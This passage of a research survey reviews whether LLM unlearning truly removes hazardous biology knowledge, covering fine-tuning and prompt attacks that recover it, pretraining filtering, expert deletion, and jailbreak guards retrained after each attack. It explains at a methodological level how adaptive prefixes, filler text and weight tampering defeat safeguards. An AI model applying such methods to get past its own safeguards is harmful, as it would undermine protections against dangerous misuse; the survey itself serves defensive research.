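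The refusal-trained model is the control, since nobody claims that refusal training removes knowledge. Every attack except reading the intermediate layers recovered more from the RMU model than from the control, even though Łucki and colleagues call RMU state-of-the-art. The same attacks recovered less from the NPO model than from the control, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. This is encouraging for Safe Unlearning. But the ten examples still restored two thirds of what the NPO model had lost, and its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, had fallen from 58.1% to 52.1%.

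The prompt search bears most directly on unseen jailbreaks, because it produces text that can be added to a prompt. RMU's developers had already tried GCG and reported that it didn't work, which Dang and colleagues attribute to the scrambling. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to look for text that stops the scrambling from starting. They used only six of the benchmark's questions in the search, but the resulting prefix raised accuracy across the benchmark by 24 points. Adaptive attacks of this kind have broken many published defences in machine learning. This one came about six months after RMU, so it is a fair test of whether unlearning stops attacks invented after the defence was built, and RMU failed it.

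Two things limit what an attacker would gain. First, Łucki and colleagues needed the model's weights to find the prefixes. Second, choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is easier than writing out a procedure. Some prefixes got the RMU model to converse about the topic again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident, and the prefixes with the best multiple-choice scores did not always restore its ability to converse.

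### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning on the forget set can recover knowledge with little compute, but it can also reteach the facts being tested. Deeb and Roger avoid this by choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearn all of the facts and then split them into a set $T$, which the attacker gets, and a set $V$, which the attacker never sees. They fine-tune the model on $T$, as an attacker would, and test it on $V$. Relearning $T$ shouldn't help with $V$ if the model has lost the facts, but it may bring back both sets if the model still stores them and has only learned not to output them.

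They tried this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which raises the model's loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set) and training on incorrect answers. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

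For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing alone scores about 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original accuracy above chance. But most of the knowledge remained. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on questions it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining recovered the forgotten years.

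The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again only hid these, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had recovery rates below 35%. A model that knew nothing would still have a rate of at least 25%, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. If so, unlearning methods will look better on invented facts, which are common in benchmarks because they are convenient, than on the dangerous knowledge a model learns in pretraining.

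In a smaller experiment relevant to SafeLLM, Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning loss only to the tokens that state the year, instead of the whole sentence, and found no significant difference. They used ordinary training rather than SafeLLM's direct edit of the weights, so SafeLLM could behave differently. But the result is some evidence that targeting the right token does not by itself remove more knowledge.

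The test can miss hidden knowledge as well. If each fact were hidden in a separate part of a model's weights, retraining on $T$ might reveal nothing about $V$. Deeb and Roger tried to build a difficult case by training a model to withhold some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. They arranged for the knowledge to stay in the earlier layers, so they knew it was still there. The model's accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test worked in this case.

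### Prompts prepared in advance

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) attacked eight unlearning methods without changing the weights. They tried rewording the WMDP-Bio questions, translating them and adding irrelevant filler text, then looked at the model's answers and its probabilities for the four options. They didn't optimise any of these prompts against a particular model.

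One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains a model to imitate somebody who doesn't know the topic. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but one kind of filler text raised it back to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The filler is a fixed piece of text that takes no special access or expertise to use.

The same filler had little effect on the other methods. Jang and colleagues describe RMU as removing the targeted knowledge, but Łucki and colleagues' results rule that out for the same base model. Jang and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers that try to read the right answer from a model's hidden states, and found nothing after RMU. Deeb and Roger point out that a probe can detect information in the hidden states but isn't powerful enough to detect it in the weights. RMU scrambles the hidden states, so the probe would fail whether or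 not the model had forgotten anything. The RMU model also put only 40% of its answers in the required format. About 40% of those were right, and Jang and colleagues scored the rest of the answers as guesses, which lowered the average to around 30%.

### Does tampering predict prompt attacks?

If attacks on a model's weights reliably showed which prompts would work, developers could use them to estimate the danger from jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn dangerous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight points during each training run. With one model released by another group, this gave them 65 models. They tested each one against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which they define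 as any change to a model's weights or hidden states.

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy and a score out of 100 for ordinary conversation for the best version from each of six methods. RepNoise pushes the hidden states for harmful text towards random noise, and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
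|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 |

Tampering recovered more than 30 points of accuracy against every unlearning method that left the model usable. TAR resisted tampering, but it left a model that could barely write, with a conversation score of 12. Che and colleagues say all the fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, though their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. The discrepancy hardly matters, because a single step of fine-tuning on 64 texts about harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

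Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that the researchers who trained the defences knew nothing about, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The success of fine-tuning is therefore a fairly good upper bound on the success of prompt attacks, so a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably withstand prompts too. But the private attack exceeded that bound on five models. The evidence is also weaker than 65 separate models would provide, because most of them are successive stages of eight training runs on one base model.

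Other groups' results are consistent with this. Che and colleagues' prompt attacks got RMU to 34% and ELM to 38%, while tampering got them to 57% and 71%. The search adapted to RMU reached 53.9% and the filler text against ELM reached 57.3%, both far above Che and colleagues' prompt attacks but below their tampering results. The comparison is rough because the base models were different, but a developer who relied on the standard prompt attacks would have badly underestimated the risk, and looking at the tampering results would have prevented that.

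Although hostile fine-tuning gives a ceiling, it was a poor guide to which models would be weakest against prompts, because it broke nearly all of them. Milder tampering was a better guide. Deleting weights, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text and perturbing the hidden states all correlated with the success of prompt attacks, and for the first two the correlation also held, more weakly, against the private attack. When Che and colleagues used a few attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest improvement. When they switched from WMDP-Bio to the Institute's own biology test, tampering results on the old questions were of little use for predicting success on the new ones.

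Circuit breakers are the hardest case to interpret. Tampering recovered 40 points, so the knowledge was clearly still there, but the best prompt attack recovered only 2. Either an effective prompt exists and nobody in this experiment found it, or the suppression is good enough that no practical prompt can recover the knowledge. The experiments with RMU and ELM make it risky to assume the second explanation.

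### Users who can't change the weights

Someone using a chatbot through a website can't fine-tune it, delete its weights or edit its hidden states, so a defender of unlearning can argue that most recovery tests measure a danger that doesn't apply to hosted models. RMU's developers claimed protection only against people who send text, so it may be unfair to judge RMU by fine-tuning results. Deeb and Roger partly agree, writing that safety may only require making information hard enough to access, and that a model could in principle resist jailbreaks while retaining the knowledge.

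This is a good defence of suppression, but accepting it means dropping the claim that unlearning, unlike refusal training, removes the knowledge. If the knowledge is still there, the developer has to show that no prompt can retrieve it, which unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary.

Attackers don't always need the weights. The filler text worked on ELM through text alone, and Deeb and Roger cite an experiment in which people jailbroke RMU models with hand-crafted attacks, although many automated attacks had failed. Deeb and Roger prefer to test whether the knowledge was removed, because direct tests of jailbreak resistance tend to overestimate it. Testers can't try every jailbreak, and the ones they leave out may work. Che and colleagues make a similar argument, comparing tampering tests to designing buildings for several times the load they will carry. The comparison is reasonable if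 resistance to tampering is related to resistance to jailbreaks, and their data suggest a loose relationship.

The difference between hosted and open models is also smaller than the objection assumes. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and thieves can steal weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing defences against tampering, notes that the most capable open models are only several months behind the closed ones, so a defence that works only on hosted models protects a given level of ability only until open models catch up. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning, so a developer could accidentally weaken the defence in a routine update.

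In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) say they think suppressing an answer is enough against casual extraction by users who can only send prompts, but not against someone who searches systematically for ways to recover the knowledge. For hazardous knowledge they require what they call true forgetting, which means the model is equivalent to one retrained without the material, and they conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. That standard seems right for weights that anyone can download. For a model available only through a chat window, it is stricter than necessary, and a developer might reasonably accept good suppression if the tests included attacks adapted to the defence.

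### Training against recovery

Several groups have responded by training models to withstand recovery attempts. Latent adversarial training, which Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed further, simulates an attacker inside the model. For a harmful request $x$ with a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$, the simulated attacker looks for a small disturbance $\delta$ of the hidden states that makes $\tilde y$ more likely. Training then makes $y$ more likely despite the disturbance:

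$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the disturbance, $g_\theta$ is the part after it, $\mathcal L$ is the loss for producing a given answer, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. The hope is that many different jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model, so training against those effects would also protect against jailbreaks nobody has collected.

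Sheshadri and colleagues found that refusal training protected Llama-3-8B better against jailbreaks when they added disturbances to the hidden states and input representations during training. Prefilling attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after training with the disturbances. For PAIR, the figures were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%. The training data contained none of these jailbreaks, so the protection extended to attacks the model had not been trained on, although the team still found ways to jailbreak it by hand.

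Sheshadri and colleagues also report that adding latent adversarial training to RMU makes unlearned knowledge harder to relearn. In Che and colleagues' comparison, however, tampering brought RMU to 57% and RMU with latent adversarial training to 64%. On these figures, the training made RMU no more resistant to somebody with the weights, although the two studies used different settings and the combined version started from a higher score. Hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since three of the researchers who developed the training also worked on the comparison.

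Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, disturb the weights instead. They had found that fine-tuning on between 20 and 60 forget-set examples undid NPO in Zephyr-7B. Their objective therefore asks for weights that still look unlearned after the worst small change:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

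The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has unlearned its target, $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set, $\lambda$ weights it, and $\rho$ is the largest change the defence prepares for. When $\rho$ is small, the worst case is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the model so that the forget loss is both low and flat, which means a small change to the weights in any direction undoes little of the unlearning. Fan and colleagues report that it consistently improves resistance to relearning and also helps against jailbreak prompts. The attack simulated in training is a change to the weights and doesn't depend on any particular prompt or dataset, which suits the aim of covering unseen attacks.

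However, this protection only increases the effort an attacker needs. Suppose that flattening makes the slope ten times gentler. An attacker's first step then undoes about a tenth as much, but the attacker can take larger steps or more of them, and the training gives no guarantee beyond a distance of $\rho$. Similarly, RepNoise was designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger still recovered the knowledge after trying many training settings.

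*Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) adds a training stage after any of four unlearning methods and reduces recovery for all of them on Llama-3.2-3B. Recovery still increases as the attacker gets more of the forgotten data, but this alone doesn't show that the knowledge was only suppressed, because training on the data would also reteach a model that had lost it. Less knowledge also returns after training on harmless instructions, which is better evidence of removal because those instructions can't reteach it. The model has only 3 billion parameters, and none of the models in these recovery experiments is much larger than 9 billion. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) says that why unlearned models recover knowledge so easily is still poorly understood.

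Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, take a different approach and change how a model represents a request. Their method, LIRA, pairs a malign request $m$ (one that gets past the model's safety training) with a request $b$ that the model already handles safely, such as the same question without the jailbreak. If $r$ is the safe response to $b$, training minimises

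$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(b,r)\,\|\,f_\theta(m,r)\big),$$

the difference between the original model's predictions after $b$ and the trained model's predictions after $m$. LIRA also stops the response tokens from directly driving the weight changes, so that the model learns to represent $m$ as if it were $b$, and doesn't merely learn to say something different at the end. An extended version, AdLIRA, alternates two phases. Early layers learn new internal forms of the malign request that get past the defence, and middle layers then learn to neutralise them.

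Easley and Farquhar tested LIRA and AdLIRA with searches that were not used in training. Against Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, a search for optimised prompts succeeded 57.1% of the time with the model's standard safety training, 22.2% with circuit breakers, 19.0% with LIRA and 1.5% with AdLIRA. A more powerful attack feeds the model arbitrary numbers in place of tokens, which no user can do by typing. It succeeded 95.3% of the time with standard safety training and 49.2% with AdLIRA. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdLIRA cut the same attack's success rate from 93.8% to 28.1%. Easley and Farquhar treat this attack as an upper bound on what text can do, which is sensible as long as the search is good.

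The LIRA paper adapts its method to unlearning by replacing the paired requests with a classifier that recognises the forbidden subject, which lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by more than 20 points. But the paper acknowledges that LIRA doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards, and that the knowledge may still be there in a form the model can't express. The jailbreak experiments weren't designed to remove knowledge, so AdLIRA's 1.5% is evidence that a defence can protect against unfamiliar prompts while the knowledge stays in the model.

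## Models trained without the harmful material

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on hazardous text can restore what it used to know, but it can also teach it the subject from scratch. Researchers can distinguish the two effects by comparing how fast the unlearned model learns with how fast a model that never saw the material learns. A model that never saw the material is also the standard for what Shankar and colleagues call true forgetting, and testing prompts on it shows which ones would work even after perfect unlearning.

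### Same outputs, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's next-token predictions in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched. The first model now behaved almost as if it had never learned Korean, but when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. They found the same result when the skill to be unlearned was multiplication and division.

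High perplexity on harmful answers therefore doesn't prove that an unlearning method removed the knowledge. The unlearned model could assign every harmful answer exactly the same probability as a model trained without the harmful material, and still have the knowledge in its weights. Lee and colleagues tested relearning, not jailbreaks, so their experiment doesn't show that a prompt could reach that knowledge.

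Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. This suggests that distillation, which means training a new model to copy an existing one's outputs, could make unlearning more thorough. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models. If a developer distils a model after unlearning, the new model should copy its behaviour without acquiring knowledge that the old model stores but never expresses. They tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and in every case the distilled model relearned more slowly than the one it copied.

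Distilling into a completely new model costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more training to repair. The method, UNDO, matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data when used at its strongest setting in the small language and arithmetic experiments. UNDO used 60–80% of the compute that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

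UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. With Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from 2024, it slowed relearning on the WMDP questions but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They may be right, but that would mean thorough removal takes much more compute than the quick edits that make unlearning attractive.

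### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

The filter had up to two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. This caught 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The strong version of the filter deleted everything flagged. In the weak version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final training phase, which used more specialised text, and put the harmless ones back. Even when the classifier reviewed flagged documents from both phases, building and running the filter took less than 1%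 of the compute used for training.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on the biology tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored alone | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

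Leaving out the harmful material therefore reduced general ability only slightly, although O'Brien and colleagues' baseline performed well below other open models of that size.

The first two rows differ because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, the benchmark behind most of the recovery experiments. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each answer without showing the model the other options, and the filtered models scored close to chance.

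This shortcut weakens some of the earlier evidence. When an attack raised an unlearned model's score from about 30% to 45%, part of the gain may have come from the model guessing well again. Better guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the attacks that raised the RMU model's score above 60%, close to the original model's.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 papers for two passes. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training. That was more than ten times what the unfiltered model withstood when protected by post-training defences (circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training).

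Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, so the text evidently taught them nothing relevant. Models protected by circuit breakers quickly regained this knowledge when fine-tuned on the same text, so it must already have been in their weights.

The more direct evidence on unseen jailbreaks comes from two text-only attacks, neither of which was used to build the filter. One gave the model 16 solved example questions, and the other was a variant of GCG. Filtering made the models more resistant to both. Filtering worked better than circuit breakers against the GCG variant on average, but worse against the solved examples. These were base models without chat training, so they had no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. The tests show how hard it is to draw out knowledge with a prompt, but not how a filtered chatbot would respond to role-play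 or persuasion.

### When the prompt contains the missing facts

A filtered model can still use facts in its prompt, as the argument from supplied context predicts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breakers were much better at preventing such answers, because they disrupt the model whenever it processes the forbidden subject, wherever the facts came from.

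Combining the two defences therefore makes sense, and the combined models were also more resistant to several other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

The test was easy for the attacker because each abstract contained the answer and the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could answer after reading it. The test therefore doesn't show how well a filtered model could reason from a few supplied facts to an answer that isn't in the prompt.

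### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a document's harmless parts or keep its harmful ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from short quotations in its English training documents. A filter that worked on single tokens could remove the French quotations and leave the English.

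Researchers tested this approach by trying to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for harmful knowledge because the models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. A classifier labelled each token in the training data using the text on both sides, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. The researchers trained it to label whole phrases, so that all three words in "insert the catheter" would count as medical.

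They then used the labels in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as a loss of training efficiency. After token removal, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000-fold figure needs some caution because it seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest model they trained. They scaled the data with the model, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest.

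The tests of actual answers are easier to trust. The largest models scored close to chance on two medical exams after either kind of filtering. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores but didn't affect scores in other subjects. The token-filtered models answered free-form medical questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, according to the paper's text, or as little as a twentieth as often, according to a figure caption. Many of their replies were repetitive nonsense, and others were coherent but false.

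The researchers also applied RMU to an unfiltered model and measured how much medical text each version needed to return to the unfiltered model's level. For the largest models, document filtering required 1.5 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, so it would have seemed to have forgotten the most if judged by perplexity, even though it needed the least text to recover.

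The factor of 1.5 for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, filters, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so they don't directly conflict. One likely reason for the gap is that medical facts appear in many kinds of ordinary documents, while the details of hazardous virology mostly don't.

Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the entire training set before the model could learn from them. Their experiment is the closest available test of SafeLLM's idea that a developer can remove harm token by token, and it shows that filtering individual tokens can work well for keeping knowledge out of a model. But SafeLLM starts with a finished model and an answer it has already given, and the experiment doesn't show that editing the weights behind a few harmful tokens will remove knowledge the model has already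 learned.

Removing a subject's tokens from the training data can make a model better at refusing questions about that subject, even though it knows less about it. In one study, a model trained without medical tokens was then taught to refuse medical questions. It refused new ones twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without noticeably refusing more of the other questions. With document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford, who ran the study, think the token-filtered model learned to separate words it had trained on from words it hadn't. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily make it refuse one branch of a filtered subject and discuss another.

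### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Filters sometimes miss harmful documents, and a model can learn from even one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes letting the model learn the harmful material in a chosen part of the network. During training, examples from the forbidden subject update only that part, which the developer deletes afterwards.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version of the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme. For each text labelled forbidden, they calculate the weight changes as usual but apply only the changes to the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model normally.

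That remaining text includes any harmful material the labels missed. When a filter misses harmful text, the model trains on it as usual. With this method, once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the forbidden subject. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the rest of the network learned as much from it as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens, a leakage rate of 0.7%.

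Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to an ordinary model's level in biology. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed the same amount, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million. Their method used about 5% more compute to reach a given level of general ability. They didn't test for dangerous knowledge because the models were too small. They expect facts supplied in the prompt to get round the defence.

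All of this has to happen during pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with finished models of up to 35 billion parameters. They used mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains the router to send hazardous text there, and then deletes the new experts. Since some of the hazardous knowledge stays in the original weights, they finish by applying RMU lightly.

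On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, REX lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4%, and deleting the experts changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model unlearned with RMU.

This looks like durable removal in a much larger and more recent model than those in the other experiments. The result is useful for a company that wants to keep training its own model, but it's weaker evidence about attackers. Jin and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model with the extra experts attached, so the experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that comes back during training, and the developer then deletes them again. Somebody who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it won't add and delete experts this way. REX also leaves the attention weights unchanged while it moves the knowledge, so removing any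 hazardous knowledge stored there depends on the RMU step.

### Harms that filtering misses

Filtering comes closer than unlearning to protecting a model against new prompts, because a prompt can't draw out facts that the model never learned and can't work out. But the developer has to know the harmful subject before training. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from a collection that includes the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so their test measures success on a harm they had specified very well. Their filter wouldn't protect against a new type of cyberattack, and extending it to cover one would mean training the model again.

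It is also hard to separate a hazardous subject from the harmless material around it. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of what it flags is harmless. A looser filter would keep more useful biology, but also more material that, Barez and colleagues warn, a capable model might use to rebuild the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier finds tokens about a subject, which aren't necessarily the ones that teach a model the ability.

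Some harms don't depend on rare knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects in which models pretrained with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as insulting people or going along with a harmful request. This fits the failures of Safe Unlearning on hateful essays. Even perfect removal of dangerous knowledge wouldn't stop those jailbreaks.

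Filtering could work better or worse on larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, its effect grew with model size, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues point to research on planted training data, in which the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of harmful material, a filter for a very large model might need to be much more accurate. None of the filtered models here has more than 6.9 billion parameters.

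Search tools are a more immediate problem, since an agent that can browse the web can fetch what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could do the same search without the agent. That argument is convincing when the answer is on one page, but less so when an agent can find twenty papers, understand them and combine them into a plan. Rathi and Radford see one advantage for the defender, which is that a model that has to reason through an unfamiliar subject writes down more of its reasoning, giving a monitoring system more text to check.

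### Filtering in released models

Several large developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues cite Google's technical report on Gemma 3 and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and Shilov and colleagues also cite OpenAI's model card for its open gpt-oss models. As of August 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the developers they cite had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a refusal from one of these models reflects missing knowledge or ordinary safety training.

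O'Brien and colleagues released their models with and without filtering, and with and without circuit breakers, but withheld the filtered-out documents as a precaution. Researchers can use these models to compare a new unlearning method with training without the harmful material, on the same architecture.

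## Defences that are updated after each attack

Unlearning and pretraining filtering both require a developer to choose which subjects to protect before an attack. In a reactive defence, the developer waits for a jailbreak to succeed, collects examples of it and updates a safeguard to block it. The safeguard is usually a separate model, called a guard, that reads prompts or answers and flags the harmful ones. A developer can retrain a small guard in hours without changing the main model.

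A guard that nobody updates is weak against new jailbreaks, much as refusal training is. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a test of LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard, on 100 harmful requests. The guard blocked 72% of the requests when they were worded plainly, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised using three kinds of jailbreak it had not been trained on.

### Patching from a single example

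*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed and should get better at spotting and blocking them quickly. It points out that people publicly broke circuit breakers, one of the strongest defences of the time, within hours of their release.

Their experiment used six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers, and prompts filled with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each. In a step they call proliferation, a language model made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks for other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a guard on these imitations and on ordinary user queries, and set its threshold to keep refusals close to their previous level. JPU multiplies successful attacks in a similar way, but uses them to change the model itself.

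Updated with one example of each attack strategy, the guard cut the success rate of new prompts using the same strategies by 99.6%, averaged over three protected models. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each strategy, such as Morse code when the example had used a simpler cipher. The guard cut the success rate of these variants by 93.6%.

How far a patch generalises depends on how the developer makes it. Filters that match patterns of characters worked well against the original attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on repeated copies of the observed examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% when they trained it on the full set of imitations.

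A guard patched with one example of each attack protected against variants it had never seen. It reduced attack success rates by about as much as Safe Unlearning, which cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on Llama by 98.8%. Since the guard's method is designed as a patch, success on some unseen prompts can't show that unlearning is more than a patch.

Safe Unlearning passed a harder test than the guard did, because its training included no jailbreaks, while the guard's included an example of every strategy. Peng and colleagues patched all six strategies together and didn't measure protection against a seventh. To find out whether unlearning protects better than patching, researchers need to compare them on attack families left out of the training for both.

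### A detector that ages

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how well detectors work as jailbreaks change. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on prompts, and others came from forums such as Reddit and Discord. The harmless queries came from logged conversations with a chatbot.

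One jailbreak detector, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, was fine-tuned on the first of ten months of data and then left unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Another version was retrained every week, using its own predictions as labels for the new data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better.

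Self-labelling depends on a well-trained first detector, though, because a detector retrained on its own labels can repeat its early mistakes. When the first detector learned from one week of labelled data instead of a month, self-labelling caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly less than the 98.0% caught with no retraining. Retraining with human labels caught 99.8%.

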